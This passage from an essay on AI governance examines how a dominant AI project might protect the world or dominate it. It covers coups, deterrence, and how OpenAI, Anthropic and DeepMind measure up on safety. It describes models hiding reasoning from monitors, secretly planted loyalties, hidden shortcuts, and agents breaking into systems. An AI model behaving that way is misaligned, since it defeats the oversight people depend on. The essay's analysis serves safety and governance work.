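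Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a banking regulator chooses its own examiners and can order a bank to change, while AI companies choose their evaluators, who can only publish what they find. Publication can embarrass a company, but in a fast takeoff the harm might come before the embarrassment had any effect.

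### How others judge AI developers

Published assessments measure some of the same qualities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven experts graded nine companies using public documents and a survey, which five companies answered. The governance indicators cover much of what Yudkowsky means by trustworthy command, including whether a company's legal structure puts safety before profit and whether staff can safely report concerns.

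The index differs most from Yudkowsky's criteria on openness. A company gains credit for publishing the instructions and behaviour rules it gives its models, while Yudkowsky would reward it for keeping research secret. A company can do both, because behaviour rules are of little help to someone trying to build a model. The index doesn't rate a company's lead. The Future of Life Institute also can't judge how well companies protect their weights, because they rarely disclose this, and it has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

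The overall grade is an average, so it can hide a fatal weakness. A company with an A in five areas and an F in existential safety would average 3.33 out of a possible 4.3, or a B+. Averages are reasonable for comparing companies' general conduct, but the lowest grade matters more for a project that wants to use dangerous AI on everyone's behalf, because excellent privacy rules can't make up for having no way to control the AI.

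In his AI Lab Watch scorecard, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) took a more selective approach to openness. He wanted companies to share information on incidents, risks and capabilities, but to withhold some research that would make AI more capable. He also assessed whether companies had plans for using their AI to make the world safer, which is close to protective use. None of the seven companies scored above 26% on planning.

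Companies have also written safety policies for themselves, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them. The policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks, and describe how the company would then protect the model's weights and restrict its use. Outsiders can hold a company to these specific commitments, but the company can rewrite them. According to the Future of Life Institute, four leading companies have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

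### Six tests for a real project

These sources suggest six tests an outsider could apply without sharing Yudkowsky's view of takeoff. The tests combine his two criteria on secrecy, replace the expert's mindset with evidence others can examine, and add the outside checks he left out.

| Test | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is there evidence that its AI is safe? | Outsiders have repeated varied tests, including some the developers never trained on | The model passes the company's own tests |
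| Does it have a usable lead? | It is months ahead, rivals can't easily copy its methods, and it has a plan for spending the time on safety | It has the best benchmark scores |
| Is it secure against theft? | Skilled teams with a state's resources have tried to take the weights and failed | Staff have signed confidentiality agreements |
| Are its leaders able and willing to stop? | A named body can halt the work and has done so at real cost | Leaders have made a pledge that they can rewrite |
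| Do its aims serve everyone? | Binding rules limit what leaders can do with the AI and share its benefits | It has a generous mission statement |
| Do outside checks have force? | Checkers whom the project did not choose see what they ask for, and someone can act on their findings | The project selects its assessors and controls what they see |

A project should pass all six, though the standard can be lower for a narrow use of AI than for a broad one.

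Some of the tests conflict, since limiting how many people know about a project's work makes it more secure but weakens outside checks. The project can ease this conflict by separating information that would help someone build the AI from information that shows whether it is dangerous. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) takes this approach. It acknowledges that transparency sometimes reduces security, and recommends that companies publish how they will make decisions about risk and protect whistleblowers much better. Some information belongs to both categories, though. A new training method, for instance, may be both a project's most valuable secret and the most likely source of a hidden fault.

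Being willing to stop makes it harder to keep a lead. Gathering the evidence needed to pass the first test takes time, which could make a project fail the second. If any one of five people can halt the project, a reckless chief executive is less dangerous, but false alarms are more likely. For a project with an 18-day lead, losing a week to a false alarm would be serious. One compromise is to let any of the five order a pause of a day or two and require a majority to extend it.

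A long lead also makes the last two tests harder to pass. While it gives careful leaders more time for safety work, it increases their power over everyone behind them, including the outsiders who are supposed to hold them to their aims.

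## What would stop the protector from dominating everyone else?

A project strong enough to stop every dangerous rival may also be strong enough to rule them. Aligning its AI would not remove this danger, because the people the AI obeys may intend to take power, and an AI that obeys reliably is more useful to them than one that doesn't.

Reducing one danger can therefore increase another. In the earlier example, using an AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe (a) and left a 20% chance of a later one (q), for a total risk of 28%. Suppose better alignment halves a to 5%, but the project then trusts its AI with so much that q, which includes the chance that someone seizes power, rises to 25%. The total risk is then about 29%, slightly higher than before.

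*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Alignment alone removes only one, a takeover by misaligned AI. The other four are misuse by whoever controls the AI, a preventive war by states that fear being dominated, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AIs that each obey their own users.

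### How large a lead is decisive?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or power large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as enough for "complete world domination". The argument that AI could provide such a lead is that a state or company could use millions of AI workers to automate and speed up its science, industry and planning, then turn its economic and technical superiority into military superiority.

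A fast takeoff makes such domination more plausible because a lead of a few months can amount to years of progress. Chan and colleagues add that checks on power, whether between states or between branches of one government, "work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more doubtful. They imagine AI improving through numbered levels. AI at some level, say 30, may be able to overpower only a rival far behind, at level 15, though supporters of racing seem to assume it could overpower even AI at level 29. If the leader starts one level ahead and climbs ten levels a month while its rival climbs one, it opens a 15-level gap in under two months. If the rival climbs eight levels a month, the same gap takes seven months, giving the rival much longer to steal the leader's weights, copy its methods or attack its data centres.

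The leader would also have to turn better software into military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that militaries are slow to gain dominance from general-purpose technologies, based on earlier examples. Armies still need large numbers of weapons such as drones, and the leader could have excellent designs long before it had the factories to build them.

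Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle, since a state cannot safely dominate a rival that could destroy its cities in retaliation. AI might weaken this deterrent by finding hidden submarines and missiles, or by guiding autonomous weapons against command systems. A rival that suspected this might ready its missiles to launch at the first warning of an attack, even an ambiguous one. A lead in AI can therefore cause a war before it is decisive, whether or not it ever would be.

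An intelligence explosion could also leave nobody with the advantage, because its speed makes people more likely to lose control of the leading AI. Chan and colleagues add that AI may become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so generally, and that new technology may spread quickly enough to preserve a balance of power. These points make world domination less likely than supporters of racing assume, but they offer much less protection to people in the leader's own country.

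### How AI could help a small group seize power at home

To take over its own country, a group needs an advantage over that country's army, courts and legislature, but not over foreign nuclear powers. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

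Coups have always needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners tried to remove the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Suppose a plot needs 20 officials, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 12%. If obedient AI replaces 15 of the officials, that chance rises to 59%.

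Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. The most direct is for a head of government or a general to replace staff with AI workers loyal only to that leader. This could happen gradually and for ordinary reasons, such as saving money. Each replacement might look harmless, but together they would remove the people who could refuse an illegal order.

A project's leaders could also make the AI secretly loyal to them. It would serve its customers normally and pass its safety tests, but side with the leaders when it mattered. Military robots with such a loyalty could stage a coup after the army deployed them. If AI does most of the research in a takeoff, a few insiders could plant the loyalty with little help from other people, and the AI could pass it on to the successors it helped to build.

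The third way is exclusive access, in which a few people inside a project or government have an AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design. They could use it to gain influence step by step until they could take over. Nobody outside would need to know that the AI existed, so opponents might not understand why they kept losing. Chan and colleagues give the example of using the AI to persuade key decision-makers one at a time.

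### Which safeguards would work, and who would enforce them?

Most of the safeguards below come from *AI-Enabled Coups*. Chan and colleagues also recommend reporting requirements.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | Who would have to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| AI refuses to help anyone seize power illegally | AI workers that obey one leader in everything | Developers, and the public bodies that buy the AI |
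| Experts examine models for hidden loyalties | A loyalty planted by a few insiders | Auditors from outside the project |
| Several institutions can use the strongest models | Exclusive access | Lawmakers, since a project may gain by refusing |
| Armed forces and agencies buy AI from independent suppliers | One hidden loyalty that reaches every system | Procurement officials and the legislature that funds them |
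| Projects report what their internal models can do | Secret use of a model nobody else knows about | A regulator that can inspect the project |

An AI's refusal offers little protection if the leader can order engineers to retrain it. A project could require several people to approve any change to the AI's rules and keep a record that outsiders can read. Armed forces might still resist buying an AI that can refuse orders, because it could fail in the middle of a battle if it wrongly judged a lawful order to be illegal.

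Auditors can find a model's hidden aims, at least in experiments. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. Auditors looking for hidden loyalties therefore need much more access than ordinary customers have. A loyalty planted by people trying to evade an audit would probably be harder to find than one planted for research.

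Sharing the strongest models spreads power but gives more people a chance to misuse them. The leading project could ease this tradeoff by giving others monitored access to a model while keeping the weights secure. A legislature, for example, could use the model to examine the government's plans but couldn't remove the model's safeguards. The project could still cut off the legislature's access in a crisis, so lawmakers would also need a second supplier.

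Enforcement is hardest when the enforcer is the one seeking power. An agency that answers to the president can restrain a company's chief executive but cannot be relied on to restrain the president. Companies can also act as a check, because they sometimes refuse governments. Amodei says that Anthropic would not let its models be used for autonomous weapons even under threat of legal sanctions, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. But a chief executive who can veto a government's use of AI also holds a lot of unelected power.

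*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no single country controls everything. It also argues that agreements to share power are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. Everyone has a reason to limit the winner's power while nobody knows who will win, but the winner no longer has that reason afterwards.

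Today's reporting rules would not give much warning. Chan and colleagues find that these rules either don't properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report.

### Could rival states deter a bid for dominance?

Other states might not wait for domestic safeguards to work. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, propose a system of deterrence. Each state would threaten to disable any rival AI project that seemed likely to give its owner dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

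A state trying to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence would begin with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors think stopping a rival this way would cost less and work more reliably than trying to win a race. If every government expected others to wreck such a bid, none would have much reason to start one.

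Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study because it could buy time for safety research and diplomacy, but they doubt it would last. As methods and chips improve, a project will need fewer chips for the same result and could spread them over many sites, making it harder for rivals to detect and destroy.

Sabotage may also fail. Even in wartime, cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, and an AI project could use its own AI to repair its defences. The 2026 tests in which AI broke into a hardened simulated network suggest that attackers are improving too, though nobody was defending that network. If defenders can stop such attacks, bombing will be the only threat left.

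States would also have to agree on what justifies an attack. A missile launch is a clear event, but AI improves continuously, and a level of ability that seems alarming one year may be ordinary the next. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a bid for dominance in a given year, and a state's intelligence services detect 80% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of years without one. The chance that an alarm is correct is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%, so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had made no bid.

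The protector could wait for better evidence, but a fast takeoff makes waiting risky. If the rival is moving at ten times today's pace, then in the month the protector spends confirming the alarm, the rival makes as much progress as it would in ten months at today's pace.

A mistaken attack could lead to nuclear war. One government might fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed another was training its strongest model there, and the other might retaliate. Deterrence also depends on governments agreeing that AI could give one of them dominance. A government that doesn't believe this won't expect others to bomb a data centre over it, and may keep developing AI until they do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a race could also cause a nuclear war, and don't claim to know which danger is greater.

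A project preparing to shut down dangerous AI everywhere would look much like one preparing to rule the world, because both need enormous computing power, secrecy and the ability to overcome rivals. A state that could not tell them apart would have reason to sabotage both.

### What would make holding back the better choice?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple matrix to test the view that a state should race to AGI for its own sake. Two states each choose whether to race, and each outcome has a value. They start with the matrix as supporters of racing see it, and then change it three times:

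| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner gains a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The order of the numbers matters more than their exact size. The supporters' version is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0), so both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

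The dangers of a race make that outcome worse, but they do not change anyone's choice, because a state whose rival is racing still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The next change makes racing alone worth no more than mutual restraint, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. However, racing never does worse than holding back in this version, and it does better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race.

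The benefits of cooperation therefore decide the result. Once mutual restraint is worth 5, the game becomes a stag hunt like the one in Carlsmith's example, and each state does best by matching the other. If p is the chance that the rival races, holding back is better when:

5(1 − p) > 3(1 − p) + p

This is true when p is below two-thirds. The increase from 3 to 5 depends on states being able to cooperate, for instance on safety research and preventing misuse, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open how likely that is.

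Strong enforcement could have a similar effect. In the third version, if sanctions cut the value of racing alone from 3 to 2, a state should hold back when p is below one-half. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that few concrete proposals exist for penalties strong enough to stop a major power.

They argue that no state can be certain its rival will race, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain. In 2025 they did not think an AGI race between states had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. In September 2026, President Trump gave the US lead over China as his reason for rejecting limits. That reasoning is closer to the view they oppose.

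A protective project could do most by raising the remaining number, the 0 for holding back alone. It is so low because the state that holds back expects the winner to dominate it. Suppose the leader could raise it to 1.5 by convincing its rival that losing would be tolerable. In the last version, the rival would then do better by holding back whatever the leader did. It would get 5 instead of 3 if the leader held back, and 1.5 instead of 1 if the leader didn't.

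### What assurances could others check?

A project's promise not to dominate anyone is hard to believe, because if the project gained a decisive advantage, it could break its promise and nobody would be able to punish it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a preventive war is especially plausible when a state can't credibly commit itself in advance. An assurance is therefore most useful if others can discover a breach while they are still strong enough to respond.

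How well inspections constrain the project depends on how often they happen. If inspectors visit every three months and the project can speed up tenfold between visits, it could make two and a half years' worth of progress in that time. With weekly visits, it could make ten weeks' worth. In a fast takeoff, inspectors would probably need to be present all the time, or receive continuous data from instruments on how the project uses its chips.

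Inspection can also expose the project's secrets, so Carlsmith suggested an AI inspector that is deleted afterwards. Limits on the size of training runs are easier to verify than limits on a model's aims, because inspectors can count chips and measure the power they draw.

A project could also restrict its own use of AI. It might allow its AI to repair software and test other models, but forbid it to design weapons or break into foreign networks. Outside inspectors could check records of the AI's work against these rules. For the most powerful systems, the project could require approval from people appointed by other governments before any large training run or new use. This would make abuse harder, but it would also let a single government block action in an emergency.

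Other countries don't need to trust a project as much if it gives its defences away. A country can inspect and install a software patch without knowing the sender's motives. If the project shares its defences as soon as it has them, rivals lose less by being behind and are harder for it to attack. They would still have reason to fear weapons or software vulnerabilities that the project had kept secret, so sharing defences works best alongside inspections of the project.

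Amodei has suggested a broader assurance involving more than one government. When CBS asked him in September 2026 about giving Anthropic's technology to the government, he said it should go to "the right combination of governments", because one government could abuse it as easily as one company could. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes the exchange, in which he hesitated over "handing over" the company and preferred some kind of oversight or joint governance by elected governments. He expected this to take years. It would reassure citizens of the democracies involved more than it would China.

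The article objects that a democratic process would first ask people whether to build such AI at all. On that view, the most important decision has already been made by the time people are invited to help govern the technology. This is a serious objection to any protector, because people who never agreed to the project may not accept its protection.

### Should people ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI?

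Some people at AI companies expect that no human group will dominate the others, because AI will be in charge. This view caused a public dispute in November 2026. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed researcher at a large AI company on rule by AI once superintelligence exists: "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go." The researcher did not want this outcome, but feared human extinction more.

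Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus". In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry share it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball urged the audience to reject it.

Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which people should prefer once statistics show they are safer. Mills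 also quoted Amodei, who said in February of decisions on which lives depend that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but also that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

Executives at rival companies had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in return for all their control over the future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

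Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose supporters have always promised faster and better decisions. Even if they were right, he wrote, society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He distinguished governing society from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, and said he had mixed views on automating such tasks. He accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its story and notes that Altman's and Amodei's stated positions are similar.

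The comparison with cars works for tasks that people repeat millions of times and can score. Governing a country is not such a task, because there are few cases and citizens disagree about what counts as success. People can also take a bad car off the road, whereas an AI that controlled the police and the army could prevent them from replacing it.

Handing power to an AI would not solve the problem of a dominant project either. Somebody has to choose and train the AI that takes charge, so a project that gave power to its own AI would first have to take that power from everyone else. Amodei made a similar point in his reply, counting this as a form of the usurpation by AI companies that he opposes. If the AI had a hidden loyalty, the problem would be worse, because people would believe their ruler was impartial.

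People could also lose control without anyone deciding to hand it over. A company or army that waits for human approval may lose to one that lets AI act without it, so each has a reason to delegate a little more. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Voters who cannot follow what their government's AI is doing would keep their legal powers but have little idea how to use them.

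This may happen first in AI research. Amodei wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision, but he did not say where the limit on Claude's role should be. Claude already wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* argues that no AI company has a workable alternative to handing control to AI. The only alternative Mowshowitz knows of is not building superintelligence. Leike has also rejected the handover view, and Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks people could stay in control by using trusted AI to monitor other AI and keep dangerous systems weaker. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce.

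Using AI for protection will make it harder to distinguish carrying out tasks from governing. An AI that defends a power grid may have to disconnect an attacker within seconds, before any official could approve the action. People can still write the rules in advance, review each decision afterwards and keep the ability to switch the system off. A cap on AI progress would give them the time they need to do this properly. But without an agreement, a project could impose a cap on its rivals only if it already had the power to dominate them.

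## Do today's AI companies meet the tests?

No company passes all six tests on the evidence available in December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their work and given outside evaluators access, but each chose its own evaluators and decides for itself when to continue. Google DeepMind supports a joint slowdown, but outsiders know less about its plans.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
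|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that its AI is safe | Writes safety cases before major training runs, but its main monitoring method is getting weaker | Publishes detailed risk reports, which disclose serious lapses in training | Has published some failures, but took months to disclose three break-ins |
| Usable lead | Little or none over Anthropic | Little or none over OpenAI | Probably behind both |
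| Security against theft | Its own test agents got into its systems | Recently found over 18,000 security issues in its systems | Little public evidence |
| Able and willing to stop | Paused its most capable models in September | Delayed a training run by at least six weeks | Supports slowing down together |
| Aims that serve everyone | A nonprofit controls the company, but their boards overlap | A trust helps to choose the board | Part of a listed company |
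| Outside checks with force | Four assessors, within limits OpenAI agreed | Six METR staff with wide access | METR reviewed its internal models in early 2026 |

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

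Such a promise could give a careful project the longer lead it needs. Suppose the project is one month ahead of OpenAI and five months ahead of everyone else. If OpenAI stopped competing, the project's lead would grow to five months, and OpenAI's chips and researchers could help with safety.

The promise would be hard to trigger, because OpenAI would judge whether the rival shared its values and how close it was to AGI. Anthropic is the obvious candidate today, but the two companies are nearly level, so OpenAI could reasonably say that Anthropic won't reach AGI first. A careful project needs the least help when it is clearly ahead, which is also when the clause works best.

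It is also unclear whether the promise still stands. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company's newer principles, published in April, do not mention stepping aside (Euronews, 2026). In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This statement commits OpenAI to much less, since it includes no trigger and no promise to stop competing. Altman also promises to explain when and why the principles change, but does not explain what happened to the promise to step aside.

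The newer principles also have a different aim, which is to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. Euronews reports that Altman has elsewhere compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and argued that nobody should have the ring. Helping one project finish first would conflict with both that aim and his argument.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment of its own models if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

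Anthropic (2026) replaced this in February with version 3.0. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and a board member said the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review, and includes an appendix on how the company's commitments depend on competitors. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

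Zvi Mowshowitz's main complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is that the policy requires nothing before a release, so Anthropic can simply release a model. Mowshowitz also reads the policy as firmly committing Anthropic to safety only while the company is in the lead. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's Heidy Khlaaf says Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Khlaaf thinks the policy had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from current chatbots.

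Anthropic is right that a pause by a company in second place does little to reduce the risk if the leader carries on. But a promise to pause only when ahead depends on who judges which company is ahead. If OpenAI and Anthropic both made that promise, and each believed the other was slightly ahead, neither would pause.

### What the companies plan for self-improving AI

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher. *An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the fullest account of the plan. Pachocki wants the AI researcher to work on alignment, and he wants to find ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself. He calls for "extreme caution" and thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its systems at full speed for much longer.

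OpenAI nevertheless directs its research towards self-improvement, because Pachocki believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He also says that speeding up AI research may not be the right choice for researchers as a group. Each company can therefore think the race is unwise and still take part, like the two states in the matrix, for which racing was always the better choice.

Pachocki proposes that companies use their automated researchers to improve alignment and monitoring, and coordinate to slow down when alignment and monitoring fall behind. He wants voluntary safety policies to become compulsory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce, and says OpenAI will hold back on its own where necessary. He considers defence against other AI the best argument for training smarter models quickly, but warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

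OpenAI made this more concrete on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman co-wrote. It proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safeguards improve. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI would set it partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next token an average probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower perplexity means better predictions.

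A likely reason for basing a safety limit on perplexity is that models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. But perplexity misses much of what later training adds, as Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 showed. OpenAI also proposes using other tests, and the limit would depend heavily on what those were.

Anthropic plans to slow down without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the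 danger, because researchers can learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks for a law that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a slower pace overall. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own and says it may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. During the wait, its newest model can still do alignment and security work, so safety research gets to use each new model first.

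In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly short. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where he says the only safe choice is to stop the car. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is closer.

A simple calculation supports him. If self-improving AI needed six more generations to reach the level Häggström fears, six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, about the extra time Amodei says he wants. The delays would be shorter in practice because older models could continue capability research during each wait.

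Anthropic could hardly adopt the longer wait alone, though. If its rivals were moving ten times as fast as today, they would make two and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace in 90 days, and up to four and a half months' worth even in 14 days. The proposal therefore depends on a law that applies to every company.

Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, also supported Amodei's September proposal, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Earlier in the year, Hassabis and Amodei had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

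### Have they actually slowed down?

OpenAI says that in September it suspended work on its strongest models, including training, to improve safety and security, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. These are significant sacrifices, but the company made them after its agents attacked another firm. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that Pachocki's essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

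Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its security is not good enough by then. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. If so, the delay is better evidence that Anthropic is willing to stop than a pause after a scare would be, but it is harder for outsiders to confirm.

Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed a training run by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. Tech Trenches still thinks some delay did occur, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But Anthropic's products arrived on schedule. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first pacing essay and two more models ten days before it went public.

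Anthropic also kept a finished model, Claude Mythos, from the public between February and June. Amodei says the delay probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. But a company can still use its best model for research while keeping it private, so withholding a release reduces misuse by customers without necessarily slowing a takeoff. Anthropic has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model, which addresses that problem more directly.

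Both companies can stop, but their leaders decided when to stop and will decide when to resume. Neither has shown that it would stop for long while a rival overtook it.

### How strong is the evidence that their AI is safe?

A company can have the best procedures in the industry and still miss a serious fault. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. The index appeared in July, the same month the Hugging Face break-in became public.

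OpenAI has since started writing safety cases before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Altman argues that older safety policies focused too much on finished models. Assessing safety before training is an improvement for a fast takeoff, in which the most dangerous models may never reach the public, but the company still judges its own cases.

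All three companies have trouble with the same source of evidence, the reasoning their models write out. OpenAI tries never to train this reasoning directly, so that a model has less incentive to hide its intentions. Pachocki says the method is nevertheless becoming less reliable, for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to train.
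- They have become better at controlling what they write.
- They can do more without writing anything down.

Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that the company had exposed models' reasoning to grading on a large scale, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company also reported that it had directly trained a production model on misaligned behaviour and had let unmonitored agents run with access to sensitive resources. Google accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's reasoning, and hidden shortcuts more than tripled. Companies deserve some credit for publishing such mistakes, because they would look safer if they said nothing. But the mistakes make the models' good behaviour weaker evidence of good motives.

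The companies' safeguard results are also hard to compare. OpenAI measured a hundredfold fall in attacks, Anthropic checked its monitors against its own incidents, and Google has three cases in which Gemini stopped. A hundredfold fall could leave an attack rate of one in a thousand or one in a million, depending on the starting rate. To learn whose protections work best, someone would have to run the same tests on all three companies' models with their normal safeguards on. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the British and American government institutes and METR among its outside testers, and any of these could run the comparison if the companies agreed.

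Security is harder still to judge from outside. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems while it delayed its training run. That work was useful, but it also shows that thousands of weaknesses were present while the company held some of the world's most capable models. None of the three companies has published a test in which a team with a state's resources tried and failed to steal its model weights.

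### What the embedded evaluators can check

In September, Altman said that giving evaluators employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In the November agreements, OpenAI gave its four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, less access than that, and less than METR's six people have at Anthropic.

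Both companies can keep some confidential details out of the evaluators' reports, and OpenAI can also ask them to delay publication. In a fast takeoff, a delay could do more harm than a redaction, because the company might have a much stronger model before the public reads a warning in the report.

The evaluators could make the companies' pledges easier to believe. METR's staff are well placed to see whether Anthropic keeps a new model out of capability research for 14 days, and whether it mislabels other work as "safety". METR could also confirm when the delayed training run begins, but it could not order Anthropic to wait longer.

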